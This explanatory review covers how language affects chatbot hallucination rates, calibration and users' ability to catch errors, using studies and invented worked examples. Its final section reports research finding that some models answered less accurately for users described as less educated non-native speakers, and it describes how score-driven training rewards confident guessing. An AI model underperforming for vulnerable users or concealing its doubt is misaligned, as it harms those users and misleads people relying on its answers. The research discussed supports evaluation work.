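# Language proficiency and users' ability to catch chatbot errors

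## How a chatbot error reaches a user, and where language matters

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. They answer in dozens of languages and make errors in all of them. The share of wrong answers can vary by language, and so can a user's chance of catching them, because most people read one language far better than any other. Researchers have mostly studied these two issues separately, with computer scientists testing the models and linguists and psychologists testing the readers.

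In an invented example, a man from Brazil who lives in Leeds takes warfarin, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting). He has back pain and asks a chatbot, in English, which painkillers he can take. In its four tidy paragraphs, he reads that paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain, and that he should ask a doctor or pharmacist before he starts any new medicine. Both statements match *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, an advice page from Britain's National Health Service. Between them is a false sentence, "Ibuprofen is also safe." The same page lists ibuprofen among the medicines that can affect warfarin. The European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers* describes Danish research on people who combined anticoagulants with NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that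 includes ibuprofen.

Portuguese is the man's first language (L1), the one he grew up with. English is a second language (L2), a term that covers any language learned later, even a third or fourth. The chatbot answers in English, so English is the output language. There are five steps from the false sentence to his action: the model produces the sentence, its wording may or may not signal doubt, he may or may not notice the error, he may or may not check, and he acts. The output language and his proficiency can both matter in this process, though seldom at the same step and to the same degree.

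### Producing and wording the error

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In work on summaries, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source document does not support it, while in question answering the test is whether the statement is true in the world. If the man had asked for a summary of a leaflet that never mentions ibuprofen, a warning against ibuprofen would count as a hallucination by the summary standard, even though it would be good advice. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) counts only confident errors, so "ibuprofen may be safe, but I am not sure" would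 be an error but not a hallucination. For questions about readers, it works best to define a hallucination as a false or unsupported statement presented as fact.

The output language may affect how often a chatbot makes errors, partly because some facts appear so rarely in the training text. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate of models fresh from their first round of training. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn, the rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A low-resource language, one with little text available for training, probably has more facts that appear once or never. This is an extrapolation from the bound, and models also carry some knowledge from one language to another, so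 only measurement can settle how large the gap between languages is.

The man's English can also matter this early, through how he writes his question, which is the subject of *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026). He could also ask in Portuguese and request an answer in English. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of any instruction for a model to judge the answer. Evaluations seldom report the three separately, so a phrase like "accuracy in Hindi" doesn't specify which of them was Hindi.

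Next, the chatbot's wording may include a hedge, which weakens a claim ("I think", "possibly"), or a booster, which strengthens it ("definitely"). In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) call these weakeners and strengtheners, and use "epistemic markers" for both. "Ibuprofen is also safe" contains neither, so the man sees a plain statement of fact.

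Hedges help a reader only if they appear on the statements that are more likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. With perfect calibration, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that gives every answer 60% confidence, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader tell good answers from bad. It lacks the ability to separate them, which they call discrimination. The man needs a hedge on the ibuprofen sentence and none on the paracetamol sentence, and a standing disclaimer at the foot of every answer doesn't help him tell which one to doubt.

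The confidence a chatbot's wording conveys can also differ from the probability the model assigns to its answer. Researchers can read these probabilities out of many systems, but users see only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines "human confidence" as a person's estimate, from the words alone, of how likely an answer is to be correct. In the paper's toy example, the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads the accompanying explanation assigns it 0.95.

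Kalai and colleagues blame the lack of visible doubt largely on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, and developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that answer "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn".

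The output language matters here because languages differ in how much hedging is normal. Linguists cited by Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers routinely use weakeners, while German and Mandarin speakers tend more towards strengtheners. A "perhaps" in Japanese may carry less doubt than its dictionary equivalent in German, so comparing the two languages by counting hedges will be misleading. The reader's proficiency hardly affects the wording, except possibly when a user asks for simpler English. The chatbot may then drop qualifications such as "in most cases" and "unless", which are easy to simplify away.

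### Noticing, checking and acting

Proficiency is how well a person reads, writes, speaks and understands a language. The usual scale in Europe is the Council of Europe's Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which describes each level by what a person can do. A1 and A2 are for basic users, B1 and B2 for independent users, and C1 and C2 for proficient users. C2 describes very successful learners. The Council of Europe rejects the common description of this level as "near-native", and professional translators work well above it. The levels are broad bands on a continuum, and a person can be at B2 in reading and B1 in writing. Both skills matter when using a chatbot, because writing shapes the question and reading determines how the user understands the answer.

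The reading scales show roughly what readers at each level may miss. An A2 reader can follow a medicine label that gives a simple command, such as "Take before meals". At B2, readers can follow long instructions with conditions and warnings, but only within their own field and with a chance to reread. They can also tell a text that informs from one that tries to persuade. At C1, they can recognise implied opinions.

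"Ibuprofen is also safe" is simple English, and the man understands it perfectly, which is part of the problem. Suppose a later paragraph of the same answer warned that anti-inflammatory painkillers can raise the risk of bleeding in patients on anticoagulants. A strong reader might notice the contradiction, but a B1 reader might understand the simple sentence and miss the harder warning.

A reader can understand a false sentence without recognising that it is false. To recognise the error, the reader needs something to compare the sentence with, usually knowledge of the subject. A Brazilian pharmacist with B1 English may well notice the error in the ibuprofen sentence, while a native speaker from Leeds who has never heard of the interaction will miss it. Any comparison of L1 and L2 readers has to separate subject knowledge from language proficiency, because immigrants and locals, or students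 and their professors, usually differ in both.

The output language also affects whether users notice errors, through the quality of the prose. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that models deliver fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident style as everything else, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) links fluency directly to the difficulty of recognising errors. When a model writes a language clumsily, the odd phrasing may put a native reader on guard, but a learner may not notice it.

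The man can then check the answer. Interviewees in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said that the stakes, their own knowledge and a gut feeling that something was off were among the things that prompted them to check. The output language affects which sources are available, and many languages have nothing as good as the NHS page in English. Proficiency affects how long checking takes, because a slow reader needs more time for a second English page. But an L2 reader can also check in another language, which a monolingual can't do. The man can ask the question again in Portuguese or search Brazilian medical sites. If the two answers disagree, he knows that at least one is wrong. Agreement between two answers from the same chatbot should reassure him less, since the model may repeat the same error.

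The last step is taking the tablet. Reliance means acting on a system's output, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that both are behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. The man may distrust the chatbot and still take the ibuprofen because it is in the cupboard and the surgery is closed. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who follows every suggestion from a very accurate system will do well but does not meet that standard.

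Language probably has a weaker effect at this point, and partly through skills other than reading. Someone who dreads phoning a pharmacist in English, for example, has fewer other sources to compare with the chatbot's answer.

### Three situations that studies mix

The phrase "non-English users" covers people with different problems. An Amharic speaker who asks a question and gets an answer in Amharic can read it fluently. If she is worse off than an English speaker in London, the likely causes are a higher error rate in Amharic, hedges that do not work as Amharic speakers expect, or a lack of good sources to check against. A man in Leeds with limited English who uses the chatbot in English gets answers in what is very likely the model's strongest language, so any disadvantage arises mostly in his reading.

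His neighbour reads no English. She describes her symptoms to the chatbot in Portuguese, has it write them out in English, and hands the result to a doctor. She can vouch for what she wrote in Portuguese, but in the English text she can check perhaps only a number or the name of a drug. Careful reading, which can help someone who reads English badly, can't help her. She needs another method, such as translating the English back into Portuguese or finding a person who knows both languages.

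Each situation needs a different remedy, because better training data in Amharic would do little for the man in Leeds and plainer English would do nothing for his neighbour. If a study compares Amharic speakers using Amharic with English speakers using English, the model's performance, the wording and the population all differ at once, so researchers cannot tell which of them caused a difference in the results.

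Testing the same bilingual people in both their languages removes the differences between populations, but for anyone who is not equally strong in both, switching the output language also changes their proficiency. A cleaner design keeps the text fixed. Yeom and colleagues do this with models, changing only the language of the instruction to judge each answer, so that a shift in the judgement cannot come from the answer. The equivalent for people is to give readers at different proficiency levels the same text, with the same false sentence in it.

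### The missed-error rate

Much of this fits into one line of arithmetic:

missed-error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the user recognises as wrong, whether by reading or by checking. Multiplying the error rate by one minus the detection rate gives the share of all answers that are wrong and go undetected. This share includes undetected errors that the user never acts on.

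With invented numbers, suppose that in one language 5% of answers are wrong and users catch 60% of those. Out of 1,000 answers 50 are wrong, users catch 30, and 20 get past them, a missed-error rate of 2%. In another language 8% are wrong and users catch 40%. Now 80 are wrong, users catch 32, and 48 get past them: 4.8%, or 2.4 times as much. The model contributes a factor of 1.6 (8% against 5%). The readers contribute a factor of 1.5, because the share of errors they miss rises from 40% to 60%. The two multiply to 2.4. The mixed cases show each factor on its own:

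| Invented missed-error rates | Users catch 60% | Users catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of answers wrong | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 8% of answers wrong | 3.2% | 4.8% |

Testing only the model would give the 1.6, and testing only the readers would give the 1.5. Both figures would be correct, but each would understate the difference users experience.

The formula is true by definition if both rates describe the same answers and the same users. Its result can be wrong when the error rate comes from one study and the detection rate from another, because the two rates may not be independent. If *Plausibility as Failure* is right about fluency, a better model may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. If the error rate fell from 8% to 4% while detection fell from 60% to 20%, the missed-error rate would stay at 3.2% despite the better model.

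The formula also counts a wrong birthday the same as a wrong drug interaction. It gives a perfect score to a user who rejects everything, so an evaluation also needs signal detection measures, which account for false alarms.

Different kinds of studies provide evidence on the two factors. Tests of models measure error rates by language and show how answers express doubt. Tests with simulated users, in which researchers rewrite the same request in weaker English, show how the wording of a question affects the error rate. Reading experiments provide evidence on detection in a second language, and translation experiments on detection when a person knows little or nothing of one of the languages. Reliance experiments come closest to measuring the final action, though they may combine several steps. In the task that Rathi and colleagues use, participants choose between relying on an answer and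 looking it up, so checking and acting become a single decision. Field evidence, unlike laboratory experiments, can show how often people end up in each of the three situations.

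## Tests of models: accuracy and confidence in different languages

The first factor in the missed-error rate is how often the model is wrong. To compare this across languages, researchers need equally difficult questions and equally strict marking in each language. Achieving both at once is hard, and some of the gaps between languages in benchmark results are probably due as much to the questions or the marking as to the models.

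### Writing comparable questions

Many benchmarks translate English questions to test the same facts in every language. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Indian languages Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the questions, and bilingual annotators reviewed about 10% of them. If a translation changes a question's meaning, a model can answer the translated question correctly and still be marked wrong. Machine translation tends to be worse for smaller languages, so this probably lowers scores more in Odia than in Hindi.

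Stricter checking of translations can introduce its own bias. *MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to translate English questions into Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. It then compared all ten pairs of the five versions of each question and dropped any question with more than two mismatches. Linguists accepted 94% to 100% of the translations in samples of 50. But the filter kept only 1,238 of 2,000 trivia questions, compared with 1,318 of 1,319 maths problems. The dropped trivia questions may be full of names and titles that are hard to translate, and a chatbot is likely to make mistakes with the same names when it answers in Thai. If so, the filtered test understates the gap between languages.

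Translated questions also reflect the interests of the people who wrote them. To allow for this, Xue and colleagues added 857 questions about life in Britain and the United States, France, China, Japan and Thailand, and asked each one in all five languages. English did well throughout, but accuracy rose noticeably when the language matched the place. In a further test, the model first identified which language a question belonged to and then answered in that language. It got 79.5% of answers right, compared with 77.7% for the best single language and 35.2% for the worst. Terdalkar and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing models. Krutrim-2, trained mainly on Indian languages, did worse than the stronger general-purpose models on general knowledge but slightly better on questions about India.

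The alternative is to write the questions in each language from the start. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš drew 25,685 articles from the Wikipedias of 30 languages and had GPT-4 write about two questions on each. These questions are closer to what speakers of those languages might ask, but they are no longer equally hard across languages. A small Wikipedia may consist largely of articles on countries, planets and famous people, which appear often in a model's English training data, while a large one also covers obscure subjects such as provincial railway stations.

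*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a huge collection of facts linked to evidence in 316 editions of Wikipedia, shows how much the choice of facts matters. The researchers sampled 2,000 facts from three tiers of languages. Tier 1 languages, including English, German and Chinese, have the most material, and tier 3 languages have the least. GPT-4o got 22.4% of the facts wrong in tier 1, 35.7% in tier 2 and 44.1% in tier 3. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, got 27.8%, 39.2% and 48.3% wrong.

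All the questions behind these figures appear to be in English, and the three tiers classify the facts rather than the language of the questions. The main text labels the first group "English", but according to the appendix, the researchers built every question from the English name of a property and the title of its subject, as in "When was Albert Einstein born?" It would therefore be wrong to cite the 44.1% as GPT-4o's error rate in low-resource languages. The result does suggest that GPT-4o makes about twice as many errors on facts from small languages, even when the question is in English. Someone who switches from Amharic to English for better answers would keep that part of the disadvantage, at least on local subjects.

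### Marking the answers

Terdalkar and colleagues gave their benchmark to 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The models had from 270 million to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable values whose number roughly indicates a model's size. For most of the benchmark's nine kinds of question, they marked answers in the easiest way, by comparing each one letter by letter with the correct answer.

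Depending on the model and the instructions, 16% to 47% of answers came in the wrong language, usually English. The main score counts these answers as wrong even if their content is right. A second score compares each answer with the correct answer in whichever language the model used, and also allows small differences in spelling. On general-knowledge questions about technology and the internet, the average was 0.09 on the main score and 0.51 on the second. Over the whole benchmark, the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 0.44 on the main score and 0.61 on the second.

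Which of the two scores is fairer depends on how well a user reads English, even though the test itself involves no users. A Gujarati speaker who reads English well loses little when the correct answer is in English, but one who reads no English can't use it.

The corrected scores still favour English. On questions with no valid answer, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Indian states have chief ministers), the models averaged 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages. The researchers also changed the language of the instructions while keeping the questions the same. When the instructions were in the language of the question, most models used other languages less often, but accuracy fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.40 for GPT-OSS-120B.

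The scores on true-or-false questions are weak evidence of knowledge in any language, because the averages by subject ranged from 0.45 to 0.59 and guessing would give 0.50. The paper ranks these questions as the easiest kind because their scores were the highest.

Letter-by-letter comparison fails for longer answers, which can be correct in many wordings. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared them with Wikipedia pages. The hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages. However, this method counts a true statement as unsupported if the reference page omits it, which is more likely in small languages because their pages tend to be shorter.

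Other researchers judge replies with ready-made automatic metrics, which can disagree sharply. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to everyday conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin. They scored the replies with FactCC, a classifier for factual consistency, and with an NLI (natural language inference) score, which estimates whether one text follows from another. On one set of conversations, GPT-4o's Farsi replies scored 99.90 out of 100 on FactCC but only 5.51 on NLI.

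The paper concludes that models hallucinate little in Mandarin and far more in Hindi and Farsi. This conclusion relies mostly on the NLI scores, since FactCC shows only small differences between the languages. Many of the listed errors are also irrelevant replies rather than false statements, so they are useless but would not mislead anyone. For example, when a speaker asks in Hindi how old someone's children are, GPT-3.5 replies that it would be happy to help.

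### Counting hallucinated tokens

A more precise method is to train a classifier to mark which tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer lack support. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, used this method to build MultiWikiQHalluA, a benchmark with classifiers for 30 European languages. They took passages from Wikipedia, each with a question and an answer that appears word for word in the passage. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the answers to include false facts, dates or numbers, mostly subtle ones, and recorded which characters it had changed. For each language, they trained a classifier on 4,000 correct answers and 4,000 corrupted ones. They then used the classifiers to label the answers that five open models gave to 1,000 test questions in English, German, Danish and Icelandic.

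| Share of answers with at least one hallucinated token | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters. The test measures reading comprehension, so a hallucination here means a departure from the passage. If Icelandic and English readers caught the same share of errors, the rate of missed errors from the largest model would be about six times as high in Icelandic as in English.

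The true gap may be smaller. Thoresen and Smart report the classifier's accuracy only for Danish and German, where it labels about 90% of tokens correctly, and not for Icelandic. They warn that false alarms may be more common in smaller languages, because the training data in those languages are noisier. Models also tend to split words in these languages into more tokens, and each token is another chance for a false alarm. This affects the figures in the table most, because a whole answer counts as hallucinated if a single token is flagged. But splitting can't explain the whole gap, because the largest model's share of hallucinated tokens, which takes the number of tokens into account, was 15% in Icelandic and 2% in English.

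ul Islam and colleagues went a step further and corrected for their detector's mistakes:

estimated hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100,000 tokens in some language and the detector flags 10,000 of them. If precision is 60%, 6,000 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Those 6,000 are three quarters of all hallucinated tokens if recall is 75%, so the true total is 8,000, or 8% of all tokens.

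With this correction, the researchers estimated rates for 11 open models of up to 9 billion parameters, this time answering from memory. Each model's average hallucination rate across the 30 languages was between 7% and 12% of tokens. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, 16.81%. The researchers found no correlation between a language's rate and either its number of Wikipedia articles or its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, and so produced more hallucinated tokens in total, but the proportion did not rise with length.

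This result is surprising, and the correction behind it is weakest in the languages where it matters most. Human annotators labelled hallucinations in only five languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25, including Sindhi and Hebrew, the researchers measured the detector's precision and recall on texts into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. In the five languages with human labels, the rates estimated with the two methods correlated strongly (r = 0.83). But the detector performed much worse on human labels than on synthetic ones. In German, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.5 on GPT-4's errors and 65.0 on the human labels. The researchers did not make this comparison for Sindhi. If the detector's recall on real Sindhi errors were 40% instead of 75%, the 8% in the example above would become 15%.

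Even the human labels are shaky, since the annotators agreed with GPT-4 more often than with one another.

Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how common errors are in the text. If a detector catches 75% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, about 87% of its flags will be right in a text where 30% of tokens are hallucinated. Where only 8% are hallucinated, about 57% will be right, because there are many more good tokens to flag by mistake. A precision measured on texts full of planted errors will therefore be too high for ordinary answers, and so will the hallucination rate estimated from it. The size of the overestimate can differ between languages.

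### Why the studies disagree

Thoresen and Smart's Icelandic figures and ul Islam and colleagues' Sindhi figure conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measured different things. Thoresen and Smart supplied the passage, so their test mostly shows how well a model reads and writes Icelandic. Ul Islam and colleagues tested what models could recall from memory about subjects covered by each language's own Wikipedia. If the Sindhi articles are mostly about world-famous subjects, the questions are easy and could hide a model's weakness in Sindhi. The *FactNet* tiers suggest that the choice of facts alone can double an error rate.

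A vague two-sentence answer contains few false tokens but also very little information. Ul Islam and colleagues deliberately measured only whether the models' statements were correct, not how much of the question they covered. A model with a low hallucination rate in Sindhi may therefore still serve Sindhi speakers badly.

Tests with translated questions are better evidence of the effect of the output language itself, because they ask about the same facts in each language. Models mostly do better in English on these tests, with some exceptions for local subjects and maths. On the maths problems in *MlingConf*, for example, both main models did slightly better in Chinese than in English. ul Islam and colleagues' result is mainly a reason not to guess a language's error rate from the size of its Wikipedia.

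They also found that models supporting more languages hallucinate more, with a correlation of 0.88 (p = 0.049). Those figures imply only about five data points, so the correlation is a weak basis for choosing a chatbot. Their finding that smaller models hallucinate more is firmer, and Thoresen and Smart's table shows the same general pattern.

Model size is the main reason not to apply these rates to today's leading chatbots. The open models in these tests have at most 120 billion parameters, many have fewer than 10 billion, and GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026. Newer systems will very likely make fewer errors in all of these languages, but the gap between languages may close more slowly. From the smallest to the largest model in Thoresen and Smart's table, the Icelandic rate fell from 60% to 19% and the English rate from 7% to 3%. The difference shrank from 53 percentage points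 to 16, but the ratio fell only from almost nine to about six. In Danish the ratio fell much further, from more than seven to less than three, so even two fairly small Nordic languages may catch up with English at different speeds.

### Detecting errors automatically

If models could reliably find errors in any language, developers could have one model check another's answers before users see them. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, tested part of this ability in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. They translated correct English answers and dialogue summaries with Google Translate and had native speakers review the translations. A language model then inserted one error into each text. The error was a wrong name or other entity, a wrong relation between correct entities (such as reversed cause and effect), or a wholly unsupported statement.

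All 14 models did best in English and worst in Hindi. GPT-4o scored highest in all four languages. On question answering, it identified the type of error in 88.6% of English cases, 85.1% of Arabic, 84.6% of Turkish and 81.2% of Hindi. On summaries, its accuracy fell from 80.2% in English to 71.6% in Hindi. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% in English and 56.7% in Hindi on question answering.

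Abdaljalil and colleagues call this task hallucination detection, but it is much easier than what a user or an automatic checker has to do, which is to find errors without having the correct text. The models received the correct text next to the altered one and didn't have to decide whether there was an error, only which of three types it was. GPT-4o had also helped to insert the errors, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of its lead.

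The kind of error affected detection more than the language did. In English question answering, GPT-4o recognised 96.1% of wrong entities but only 74.4% of wholly unsupported statements. This 21.7-point gap is about three times the overall gap between English and Hindi. If an evaluation used mostly wrong entities in one language and mostly unsupported statements in another, the results would therefore show a large difference that came from the mix of errors rather than the language.

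Some of the Hindi gap may come from the labels. Two native speakers per language classified the errors, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level) was 0.83 in English and 0.74 in Hindi. When people agree less on the right label, an equally capable model will score lower. Planting errors produced more ungrammatical sentences in Hindi and Turkish. The researchers removed those, so the test leaves out the clumsy phrasing that can alert a native reader.

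### Measuring confidence

A model that is wrong more often in Thai does less damage if it is also less confident in Thai. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring the sign, and then average these differences, weighting each bin by its size:

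ECE = Σ (nᵦ ÷ N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here N is the number of all answers and nᵦ the number in bin b. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers in some language:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20 points |

Half of the answers have a gap of 30 points and the other half have a gap of 20, so the ECE is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 points, where zero is perfect. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so underconfidence raises the ECE as much as overconfidence does, though only overconfidence makes errors harder to spot.

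The ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which Yona and colleagues call discrimination. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would give 50%. If the model in the example relabelled its 90% answers as 60% and its 60% answers as 40%, the ECE would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay the same because the order of the answers wouldn't change.

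Xue and colleagues measured both on their translated questions, with three ways of getting at a model's confidence. One takes the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, multiplies them and takes the root that corresponds to their number, so that long answers don't look less certain merely because they are long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36, and the cube root of that is about 0.71. The second asks the model whether its answer is true and reads off the probability of "true". The third simply asks for a number. Averaged over the three methods and four sets of questions, the ECE was:

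| ECE in percentage points | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23.0 | 29.8 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.8 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 34.8 |

The paper describes English as the best calibrated language. This is clearly true for GPT-3.5, but for Llama, French is level with English, and a calibration error of 23 points is poor in any language. AUROC stayed between about 64% and 71% for both models in all five languages, so their ability to rank their own answers was similarly mediocre throughout. The differences were mainly in how closely the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

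The third method is the most relevant to users because anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is. The percentages that GPT-3.5 gave had an ECE of 19 points in English and 37 in Thai, so a Thai speaker who relied on them would have been misled about twice as badly as an English speaker. Most users never ask for a number and depend on the wording of the answer. Rathi and colleagues studied hedges and boosters in five languages.

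### Why confidence does not fall with accuracy

Both models in the table are old, but newer and broader studies have found similar results. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) covers six families of models and more than 100 languages, and finds systematically worse calibration outside English. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers usually measure its confidence from the last one. According to the paper, English-heavy training biases this layer, and layers somewhat before it give a more reliable measure of confidence. The paper proposes a method that selects the best combination of layers for each language without further training.

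Part of the problem probably arises during instruction tuning, when developers turn a raw model into an assistant by training it on examples of requests and good responses. Most of these examples are in high-resource languages, those with plenty of data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) examines the effect on two benchmarks, one in 29 languages and one in 42. After models were tuned on high-resource languages, their confidence could rise significantly in low-resource languages too, while their accuracy improved little or not at all. The paper finds that label smoothing helps. This technique trains the model to assign slightly less than 100% probability to the correct answer, which discourages extreme confidence, and it needs no additional data in the low-resource languages.

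This can harm users who never see a confidence score, because developers can use the scores to decide which answers to show. Suppose a developer finds that a chatbot's English answers with at least 80% confidence are right nine times out of ten, and has it withhold answers below that threshold. In the language of the worked example, answers above the same threshold are right only six times out of ten, so the filter would protect users of that language much less.

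*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) shows this failure in models that developers fine-tune to give a probability for each option, so that other software can act on it directly. The paper uses parallel questions, which rules out differences in difficulty as the cause, and traces the problem to both the underlying model and its later training. Training in English carries over to other languages, though less well to those that are distant from English and have little data. Adding a little multilingual data reduces the problem, but some of it remains, and how much depends on the underlying model.

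One possible fix is to set a separate confidence threshold for each language, below which the model abstains. Alfarano and four co-authors (2026) analysed where to set such thresholds in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, a large study of multiple-choice questions within and across languages. Separate thresholds require test questions with known answers in every language, and these are scarcest in the languages that need them most. They also can't make confidence scores better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With an AUROC below 70%, a threshold strict enough to stop most wrong answers will also stop many right ones, and users of the weaker language will get more refusals.

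The same scores can help control costs. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) studies systems in which a small, cheap model answers first and passes a question to a larger one if its confidence is low. If the small model is overconfident in Thai, it will pass on too few Thai questions, and Thai speakers will get its mistakes more often. The paper cites earlier work in which examples from several languages reduced such miscalibration but did not eliminate it.

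## Tests with simulated users: the same request in weaker English

A chatbot's error rate may also depend on how well the user writes English. If the man in Leeds asks about painkillers in weak English, he could get a worse answer than a native speaker who asks the same model the same question, which would put him at a disadvantage before he reads the reply.

This could happen in two ways. The model might detect that he is a foreigner with limited English and answer him differently, or his wording might blur or leave out something the model needs. Researchers have tested the first possibility mainly by describing a user to the model, and the second by rewriting questions in weaker English or collecting prompts from real writers.

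### Describing the user in a biography

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-8B, all from early 2024. GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies from prompts that asked for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", with "speaks poor English" added for non-native speakers. The questions kept their original wording, so even users described as speaking poor English asked them in fluent English.

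One experiment compared four biographies with a control that had none:

| Correct answers (%) | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
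| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's drop on SciQ, from 95.6% to 69.3%, is the largest effect in the paper. Its accuracy fell about four points for less educated American users and less than one point for educated Iranian users, but 26 points for less educated Iranian users. GPT-4 shows no significant difference anywhere in this table. With another set of biographies, however, it scored two to three points lower on SciQ for all less educated users, including Americans. In a further comparison, it also did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated and non-native users.

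Llama's results are the hardest to explain as prejudice. Its SciQ score fell by 21 points for the educated American, more than it fell for the less educated one, and on TruthfulQA it did best for the less educated Iranian. When the researchers used real biographies of PhD students instead of generated ones, Llama's SciQ score didn't fall at all. Certain texts placed before a question may simply disrupt a small model's answers. Claude's result also depended on the exact text. With two other biographies of less educated Iranians, it scored about 80% on SciQ, so the choice of biography alone changed its score by about ten points.

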